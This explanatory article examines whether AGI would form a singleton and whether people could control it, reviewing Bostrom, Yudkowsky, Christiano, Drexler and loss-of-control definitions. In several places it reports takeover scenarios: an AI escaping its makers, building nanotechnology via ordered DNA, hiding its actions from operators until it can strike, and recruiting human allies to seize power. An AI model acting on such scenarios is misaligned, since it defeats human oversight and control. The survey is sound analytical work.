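# Will artificial general intelligence become a single dominant system, and could anyone control it?

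## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Researchers haven't agreed on a test for it or on what would happen once it exists. One question is whether AGI would leave a single agency in charge of the world, with no rival able to challenge it. Another is whether people could direct, correct or stop such a system, or whether a mistake in its goals would become permanent. The most pessimistic forecasts predict a single unstoppable machine with the wrong goal. But a person can expect one system to dominate without expecting people to lose control of it, or the reverse, and much of the dispute comes from writers using the same words for different things.

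### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI differ widely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated individual and leaves economic output aside, whereas OpenAI's charter stresses economic impact, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, mean a system much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, and they grant that others would call this superintelligence. Two people who disagree about whether AGI will dominate the world may therefore be thinking of different systems, one with average human abilities and one far better than any human.

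Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in almost every field. Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology means they can't build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence.

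Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary used by an online reading group, defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People who expect a fast or moderate takeoff usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates as AI gets better at improving AI. A lead matters more in a shorter takeoff. A six-month head start might be decisive if takeoff lasts one week, but it matters little if takeoff lasts thirty years.

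### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world with one power at the top. He developed the idea partly on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. In September 1998 he defined a singleton there as "a power which does not face any external competition", bound only by physical nature and by standards it sets itself. He was correcting another member who thought the idea ruled out all competition, and he explained that a singleton could keep a ruthlessly competitive ecology inside itself if it wanted one. Two months later he told the list he was still looking for a good definition. He was sure that the concept did not imply a unity of mind and had more to do with efficiency on a global scale, but he did not say what that efficiency was for.

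The standard definition of a singleton comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

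His examples are much broader than the word suggests. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their representatives decide what it does. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one that people would hardly notice from day to day, and that enforced only a few background conditions such as security. Other examples have no government. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and the cultures and their values would then together make up the "agency". Or a moral code might spread because it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people accept the code and can check who complies, everyone else has a selfish reason to join.

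The moral code is hard to fit within the definition, since it is unclear who in such a world would make decisions or collect taxes. Bostrom includes it only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. He says his cases all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. By 2014 the definition itself included that ability. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for the same reading group, gives the book's definition as one agency that makes decisions for the whole world and is strong enough to solve every major coordination problem.

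Because the concept is so broad, Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 1998 his thesis was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". The 2005 version holds only that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which might be permanent. Bostrom thought the hypothesis more likely true than not, partly because human societies have organised themselves on ever larger scales. A peaceful world federation in the year 3000 would confirm it, even if no AI had seized power. The claim that AGI, or a lead in developing it, would make one agency dominant is narrower and needs separate support.

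The number of machines also does not determine the number of agencies. A single superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, may be a collective of millions of instances that act on the world in parallel. If all of them carry out one set of decisions, they form one agency. Grace describes the opposite case, in which the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity but not form a strategic unit, because different parties control them and use them for different purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology.

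A world is unipolar if one agent is at the top and multipolar if several agents have comparable power. Scholars of international relations also use "unipolar" more loosely, for instance to describe the American lead in the 1990s. Other states still had nuclear weapons then, and the United States was far from being a singleton.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In many accounts of how AI could produce a singleton, a project first gains a decisive strategic advantage, by which Bostrom means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project could in principle gain this advantage without using it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state that gains the advantage and uses its superintelligence to stop all other AI programmes by force. In exchange, the state promises not to meddle in other countries' affairs and shares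 the peaceful benefits.

According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a dominant agent might have to be safe from every present and future attack. The advantage required also depends on the era, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, tightens the definition in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018; English version 2023). Takahashi's version requires the leader to have "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This shifts the focus from what the leader can achieve, as in Bostrom's wording, to what everybody else can still do.

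The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. In the discussion under Grace's notes, a reader suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that an atomic attack would probably have pushed Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Suppose the second reader was right. Under Bostrom's definition, the United States might still have had the advantage, because it might have withstood the Soviet response and prevailed. Under Takahashi's, it did not have the advantage if it had no effective counter to a Soviet advance. The claim that the leading AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage is therefore much stronger under Takahashi's definition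 than under Bostrom's.

Takahashi also distinguishes two reasons why no singleton might form. Treaties or political resistance might keep AI developers from gaining the necessary advantage even though it is technically achievable, in which case a singleton could still emerge later if the balance of power shifted. Or AI might stop improving before anyone could gain that advantage. He calls only the first outcome "multipolar" and the second an "ecosystem", though both are multipolar in the ordinary sense.

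### How many, under whose control, and to what end

People arguing about AGI often treat three questions as one: how many agencies are at the top, whether people can control them, and whether the outcome is good. Examples show that these questions are separate.

A state might build superintelligence first, keep it obedient and use it to subdue every rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this as a passage in world politics from anarchy to hierarchy. The result would be a singleton under human control. If the superintelligence escapes its makers instead, they write, it might itself become the hierarch. That would be a singleton that no person controls. Takahashi's ecosystem scenario involves several uncontrolled systems. Many autonomous AIs depend on one another, none dominates, and human life depends on them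 so heavily that nobody can shut them down, any more than a modern society could shut down the Internet or its power grids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both single systems and many systems among the possible causes of a loss of control.

Whether any of these worlds is good remains open. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that an AI that does exactly what its operators want can still cause a catastrophe. If it is strong enough to dominate humanity, so are the people who direct it, and they could seize power covertly or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Bostrom, by contrast, calls a machine friendly even though, by his description, no other entity could thwart its plans, so nobody could correct it or switch it off.

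The two questions are logically independent, but the answer to one can still affect the likely answer to the other. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI far stronger than humanity would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The paper starts with a superintelligence that humans can credibly threaten to punish, then weakens humanity's position in stages. The AI first becomes too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, then it has no rivals, and in the worst case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. On this analysis, the number of systems affects the outcome even when humans can no longer punish any of them.

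Whether an AI is controlled also depends on whose control is meant. The conquering state's rulers control their AI, but most of humanity controls neither the AI nor the rulers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that control comes at different levels, and that one group may have it while another has lost it in the same situation.

### What "uncontrollable" means

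A system is uncontrollable when people can neither reliably direct it nor correct or stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI on the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "or" seems to mean that losing any one of these abilities is enough under the code. The definition used here is stricter because it requires losing all of them. The difference matters because the abilities can fail separately. An operator who cannot steer a program may still be able to shut it down, and a system that follows every instruction may be impossible to withdraw because hospitals and banks run on it.

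Other definitions add that the loss must last. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing definitions for the research group Apollo in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether control can return, and on whether losing it takes a superintelligence or merely a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues reserve "strict" loss of control for maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction, so their term includes a terrible outcome by definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates loss of control from its outcome, and predicts that even permanent losses will vary in severity and not always include catastrophe.

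Control can also mean different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes several kinds that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. A system under explicit control follows orders literally. One under intention-based control works out what the speaker probably meant, and one under delegated control does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for orders. Yampolskiy holds that literal obedience is unsafe and that complete delegation amounts to losing control. An argument against either extreme does not by itself rule out the kinds of control in between, so the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence depends on which kind is meant.

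Chin and colleagues define control far more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whatever the means. By this definition, people could lose control of something they care about, such as a dependable food supply, because of disruption caused by AI, even if no AI had gained control of anything. Chin and colleagues say losses of control in this sense have long been possible and don't require anything close to superintelligence. Their definition concerns control over outcomes, while the dispute about AGI is mostly about control over the system, and a society could keep one and lose the other.

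"No one can guarantee control" is a weaker claim than "no one will have control". A guarantee would require proof in advance that a system will never escape direction, but people could keep control of a system without that proof. Engineers cannot guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet nearly all flights land safely. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, whether people lose control depends on whether AI systems gain the capabilities to undermine it, whether they tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and whether people deploy them where they have the opportunity. In early 2026 the report described early signs of these capabilities, though not at a level that would enable a loss of control, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was.

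Stix and colleagues start from the lack of any guarantee of control and reach something close to a prediction that control will be lost. Even if researchers solved alignment, they argue, systems might still malfunction, since malfunctions are difficult to rule out beforehand. Once advanced systems have enough access and authority to cause a loss of control, they conclude, a society that keeps living with them is highly unlikely to avoid one forever. This conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. If the chance of losing control is 1% a year and never falls, the chance of at least one loss in a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the centuries pass. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total for all time stays below 2%, although control is still not guaranteed.

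## The case for a single dominant system

The argument that AGI would leave one system in charge starts with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every person at every such activity could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He was comparing machines with people, so his argument doesn't settle whether one machine would also leave all the others behind. In a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that one probably would. The institute later published the debate as a book. Bostrom developed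 the case further in *Superintelligence*.

Their reasoning has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does better research, so progress accelerates.
3. The leading project's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy its work.
4. The leader can turn that advantage into the power to stop its rivals.
5. The leader has reason to use that power.

If all five hold, the first project to automate AI research forms a singleton. The leader may be the AI or the company or state that runs it. Yudkowsky usually has the AI in mind, while recent versions of the argument more often concern a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect the first state with superintelligence to overpower the rest and the state's operators to keep the AI under control.

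### AI that does AI research

Good's condition, a machine better than everyone at everything, is stricter than the argument needs. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an AI excellent at computer science but poor at charming people could still build a better AI. He reasons from two extremes. At one, natural selection produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, without foresight or the ability to write a computer science paper. At the other, he imagines a machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that runs faster and explores more ideas at once than human researchers ever have. If that machine couldn't design a better AI, he argues, people couldn't either. He guesses that the threshold for an intelligence explosion lies between the two, well short of Good's condition.

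AI could improve AI in several ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists faster chips, cheaper and better training, and improvements to the software through which a model acts. AI systems already help with parts of this work, including writing code for their successors. The premise requires AI to do far more of the work, because whatever people still do by hand limits the pace. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Even with full automation, shortages of computing power or energy could limit the pace. Proponents of the dominance doctrine reply that AI might ease those shortages too, for instance by speeding up the design and production of chips.

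### Why progress might accelerate

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the pile's output doubled every two minutes. With a figure slightly below one, the output would have levelled off. For AI, the matching figure is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If it is well below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, the world economy speeds up gradually, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If it is far above one, self-improvement becomes explosive. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence that AI will behave the same way.

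His evidence comes partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that gains in intelligence became sharply harder. He grants that selection for intelligence almost certainly grew stronger over that time, which makes the record difficult to interpret. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts from the debate, he adds that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

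Yudkowsky also argues that past growth rates are a poor guide. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could reinvest the gains in a faster or better-designed brain, as an AI could. He compares this with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of forecasts based on the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The trade-off shifted once governments tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Similarly, a growth trend that depends on human researchers may not hold once AI replaces them.

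He concludes from this that self-improvement will almost certainly either peter out or accelerate rapidly, because a gentle acceleration would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. One reader of the 2008 post replied that the post's equation, in which growth is proportional to the present level, gives steady exponential growth, which could be fast or slow depending on a constant that Yudkowsky had not estimated. That objection seems right about the equation, since showing that a feedback loop exists doesn't show how strong it is. Yudkowsky himself says he can make only qualitative predictions.

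In Bostrom's model, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). An AI that does its own research supplies more optimization power as it gets smarter, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to offset this. But there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so nobody can calculate the ratio as it stands.

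### What a six-month lead becomes

Some economists avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power. The usual starting point, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, is a 1995 model of the growth of ideas by the economist Charles Jones. Progress in a technology depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level the technology has already reached, A:

dA/dt = δL<sup>a</sup>A<sup>1 − b</sup>

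Here δ is the productivity of a researcher and a is the return to effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>a</sup>, which is less than double if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the amount of computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency of the software. With computing power fixed, the equation becomes:

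dA/dt = kA<sup>1 + a − b</sup>

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA<sup>a − b</sup>. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power rises as A<sup>a</sup>, while the recalcitrance of each further percentage gain rises as A<sup>b</sup>. The percentage growth rate rises if a exceeds b and falls if b exceeds a. If they are equal, A doubles at regular intervals.

The table compares two projects on the same path, one six months behind the other. It shows how many times higher the leader's software level is than the follower's. Month 0 is when the leader's AI takes over all of its research, and A first doubles three months later.

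| Month | a − b = −0.3 | a − b = 0 | a − b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 4 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 4 | 21 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 4 | about 700 |

If a and b are equal, the leader stays four times ahead indefinitely, because six months always contains two doublings. If a − b is 0.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before. By month 15, the leader has reached about 11,000 times its starting level and the follower about 16 times. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader makes far more progress in six months than it did at the start. If a − b is −0.3, the follower gradually catches up. The argument for a single dominant system depends heavily on whether a − b is positive and how large it is.

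The outcome also depends on the length of the lead. Yudkowsky imagines that a seven-day lead could become a technological gulf. In this example, with a − b at 0.3, that lead makes the leader only about twice as capable at month 15. A gulf would require a much steeper curve, or a leader already very close to the vertical part of this one.

The model assumes that the follower copies nothing and that progress meets no physical limit. Taken literally, it implies that A reaches infinity just before month 16, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. One reason is that every round of improvement takes time. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. At month 15 in the example, doublings take less than six days.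 If no doubling could take less than a month, a six-month lead could never exceed six doublings, or a factor of 64.

Being 700 times ahead in A means getting 700 times as much research work out of the same computers, not being 700 times as intelligent. The extra work might not help with problems that need slow experiments or information nobody has collected.

Many people doubt that a − b is large enough. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. But a lead can become more valuable without one. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff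 could put one project in a position to dominate.

### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Know-how usually spreads. Yudkowsky notes that China's economy was growing about 8% a year while Australia's grew 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge other countries had already produced. He contrasts this with the gap between early humans and chimpanzees, which kept widening because useful human genes never crossed into the chimpanzee population.

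Yudkowsky expects AI projects to be more like the two species, because leading projects may keep their discoveries secret, and their systems may differ too much internally for an improvement to one to help another. A project that can quickly reinvest a discovery may also gain more by using it than by selling it. He admits that the spread of open-source chess programs, which sped up progress through sharing, moved him some way towards Hanson's view. The point about incompatible systems has weakened since 2013, because most large language models now share the same basic design, the transformer. Secrecy is still a serious barrier, but a company must prevent leaks from both its staff and its computers to maintain it.

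Bostrom also argues that a follower might copy the leader too slowly to catch up. According to Grace's notes, the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest followers. A second project might begin takeoff before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence. Bostrom thought that even a rival who watched the leader closely would need months to switch to its approach. A reader of the notes asked why a rival with access to the code wouldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to realise that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. These delays matter only if takeoff is short. In the last column of the table, a three-month delay in copying could end the follower's chance of catching up, but in the other two columns the follower would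 still end up closer to the leader than before.

Bostrom also expects an AI project to have fewer problems with loyalty. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) explains that staff can leave for a competitor or leak secrets, whereas the parts of an AI can all serve the same goal. This helps the leader only once AI has replaced most of its staff. Until then, the company is as exposed to departures and leaks as any other, and its AI gets most of its improvements from human research, much of it done outside the company. Grace observes that during this period the rest of the world should be improving about as fast as the leader.

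In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The leader in the accelerating example passes that figure about two and a half weeks after month 15, but it never does if each doubling takes at least a month. By the same arithmetic, however, a company that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold gain, which isn't far above the limit of 64. Rising spending on AI has therefore made this premise easier to satisfy than in 2014, although rivals have raised their spending too.

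### From a lead in AI to control of the world

An AI with a large lead in software would still need a way to turn that lead into power. In Yudkowsky's usual account, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery and then much faster computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since achieved the first step, predicting the structures of most proteins accurately by 2020, but no molecular factories followed. Predicting structures was evidently not the main obstacle. A superintelligence might overcome the remaining obstacles, but the example shows that a breakthrough that seems decisive can turn out to be one step among many.

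Recent accounts put more weight on conventional military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the means he and others have in mind, including swarms of autonomous drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The last two matter most, because a state with surviving nuclear weapons can still inflict unbearable damage on an attacker. But factories and interceptors take time to build, and rivals could watch much of the construction. A software lead of only a few months might end before its owner could use it to build missile defences.

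The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are an often-cited precedent. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one reader pointed out that a few hundred men with better technology had twice defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards also had many local allies and brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies too, by advising one side in a human war, and end up in charge. The conquests suggest that a small force can win without outproducing its opponents, but they are weaker evidence that better technology alone is enough.

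More generally, Wu argues that resisting domination usually takes less than achieving it. A rival weaker than the leader needs only one reliable way to survive or strike back, and the leader may not know about every secret project. The fourth premise is therefore hardest to defend under Takahashi's strict definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom thought that a human group in the lead often wouldn't use its advantage, and that an AI would be less inclined to hold back. People are averse to risk, unsure of their aims and bad at coordinating. Most governments would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, since they value survival far more than extra territory. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept the gamble if world domination gave it a thousand times what it had, because the gamble would then be worth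 five hundred times as much to it as standing still. Wu objects that an AI with several different objectives might not choose domination at all. A government might also stop its rivals because it feared that one of them would otherwise overtake it, and a benevolent AI might do so to prevent a catastrophe.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion only about 33%. But the premises tend to be true or false together. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which one simple trick yields superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds of its discovery. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in those five seconds, so copying and secrecy hardly matter. He doesn't believe that returns are that high, but he expects them to be high enough to outweigh most other considerations. The argument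 therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who expects only modest acceleration needs separate reasons to think that rivals couldn't keep up.

### Routes that need no explosion

Bostrom's broader claim, that a singleton of some kind will eventually form, doesn't depend on any of this. The world's powers might agree to form one to solve problems that none could solve alone. His examples include arms races and a future race to colonise space that would burn up resources all of them could have used. Support for an agreement might build slowly, or a catastrophe might produce it quickly, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. AI could give states a new reason to agree. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes agreements to share power after AGI among the possible solutions to the problems of very rapid progress. States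 would have most reason to sign while none of them knew who would win the race to AGI, because each would be trading a chance of total victory for protection against total defeat. Such an agreement would create a singleton only if it could stop members from cheating or leaving, since otherwise several powers would remain at the top.

Values might also converge until all advanced societies want the same things. This would produce a single agency only if they all wanted the same state of the world, whoever brought it about. Two governments that each want their own country to come first have the same kind of goal, but that goal puts them in conflict. Even societies that wanted the same state of the world would need some way to settle disagreements about how to achieve it.

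A self-enforcing moral code, which tells its followers to favour one another, requires less agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that each follower gives up 2 units and gains 10 from favourable treatment if everyone else follows the code, and proportionally less if fewer do. Joining is then worthwhile once more than 20% of people have joined. Below that level the code dies out, and above it self-interest leads everyone to join. If people can pretend to follow the code and get away with it half the time, following it honestly is better than pretending only when membership exceeds 40%. If pretenders succeed 80% of the time, following it honestly is never better than pretending. Such a code therefore depends on reliable monitoring. Bostrom expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and wider use of cryptography to make some kinds harder to form,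 especially those with strong central control.

### The trend towards larger political units

Bostrom extrapolates from history. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, the next step is a single organisation at the top. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for the pattern but does not test it statistically.

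The early trend toward larger political units is clear, since a few hundred states now govern land that once held a vast number of independent bands and villages. But the world has moved away from a singleton since 1945, as measured by the number of governments with final authority over their own territory. The British Empire, which ruled about a quarter of the world's land a century ago, has broken up, as have the other European colonial empires. The Soviet Union split into fifteen countries in 1991. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because colonies became independent.

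International organisations have also grown over the same period, as Bostrom can reply, but they don't continue the series because they have less power over their members than nation states have over their provinces. A nation state can tax its citizens and use force against a rebellious province. The United Nations lacks two of a singleton's defining powers, since it depends on contributions from its members and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The European Union has gone further than any other regional body in making binding law, yet the United Kingdom was able to leave in 2020.

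The histories of China and Europe offer another check, because the two regions developed largely apart for long periods. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC, and later dynasties reunified it after each long division. Western Europe never reunified after the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, although several rulers tried. States grew larger and more capable in both regions, so growth in the size of political units doesn't have to end in a single unit.

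Whether the trend would continue all the way to a world state also depends on why groups merged. If they merged mainly to fight or resist their neighbours, the pressure to merge would weaken as the number of rivals fell, and a world state would have no outside enemy to hold it together. If they merged mainly because they gained from cooperating, the pressure could continue until there was a single authority, particularly if AI made it easier to govern at a distance. Wright's emphasis on mutual gains favours the second explanation, but wars of conquest created many of the states in the series. The trend therefore gives some reason to expect stronger international institutions, and much less reason to expect one with final authority.

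## The case for many systems of comparable power

The argument that AGI will leave one system in charge fails if any of its five premises is false, and critics have attacked different ones. Some expect progress to stay gradual. Others accept explosive growth but expect many projects to share in it. Still others accept that one project will lead but doubt that it could use its lead to control the world.

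### Improvements that leak and trade hands

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that most innovation comes from a very large number of small improvements, and that the famous breakthroughs add up to much less. He expects the same of AI, because he thinks a capable mind needs a great deal of detailed knowledge and many specialised parts, which no single clever algorithm could replace. Each project would make only a small share of the improvements and buy or copy the rest, while its rivals bought or copied from it, so no project would outgrow the rest of the world. Similarly, Britain industrialised first and became rich and powerful, but other countries bought its machines and hired its engineers, and several had caught up within about a century.

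The lead a secretive project could gain depends on its share of all innovation. Suppose a project makes 2% of the world's AI improvements in a year, keeps them secret and uses everybody else's. The others would then need about one more week to match it. If it made 40% of the improvements, they would need eight months. Hanson's argument therefore applies better to an industry with hundreds of similar firms than to one in which a handful of companies train the leading models. Automating AI research could concentrate innovation further, since a company whose AI did most of the research would make most of the improvements.

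A project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up the income from selling them, and in a fast-growing economy its competitors could soon outspend it on computers. But it might sell the use of its AI without revealing how the AI works, as search engine companies do with their algorithms. A government could also fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy. And a single company can keep its discoveries secret more easily than everyone else can keep theirs from it. These replies make domination more plausible for a state, or a company backed by one, than for the small team that Yudkowsky had in mind.

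### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives another reason to expect several systems of comparable power. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the economy and the armed forces, so when the best AI arrived, it would face rivals almost as productive and well armed.

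Christiano calls this a slow takeoff. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports him on the narrower question of sudden jumps. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain, and finds no convincing argument that large jumps are more likely in AI than in other technologies, where they are extremely rare.

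Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that two systems with almost identical designs can have very different effects. Chimpanzees have most of the brain design that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. He also expects an AI's behaviour to change at certain thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, and then to strike once it could hide all of them.

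Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas companies try to make AI more useful at every stage, so he expects its usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objects that this only shows why the two cases might differ, and doesn't explain how AI's usefulness will grow. The commercial history of large language models fits Christiano's account better so far, since each leading model has replaced a slightly weaker one that people already used widely. A sudden jump is still possible if there is a threshold that no system has yet reached.

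Even smooth progress might not produce several systems of comparable power. Christiano's argument is about the gap between one version and the next, but if new versions arrived every week, a project six months ahead would be about 26 versions ahead.

### Services and networks of agents

Christiano and Yudkowsky both picture increasingly capable individual systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) instead describes advanced AI as a collection of services, meaning tasks performed for people, and rejects treating it as a single mind with goals. Research and development also consists of tasks. As companies automate it, they get better tools for building further services, until AI can provide any service that people need. Drexler agrees with Good that AI will improve AI, but he doesn't expect the improvements to accumulate in one agent. His slides for a January 2019 workshop,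 *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe automated service development as a form of general intelligence. When somebody needs a new ability, automated developers build a service that has it, so the system as a whole is general even if no single service is.

The main difficulty for this view is that many people would pay for one agent that could carry out an open-ended instruction, such as "make me money", with little supervision. Separate services don't offer that until somebody joins them together, and AI companies have been doing so. Drexler calls his model partly prescriptive, and it may work better as advice about what to build than as a forecast of what people will build.

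Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply a similar idea to current AI agents. Their "patchwork AGI" is a group of agents that reaches general intelligence together although no member has it alone. Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the job. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

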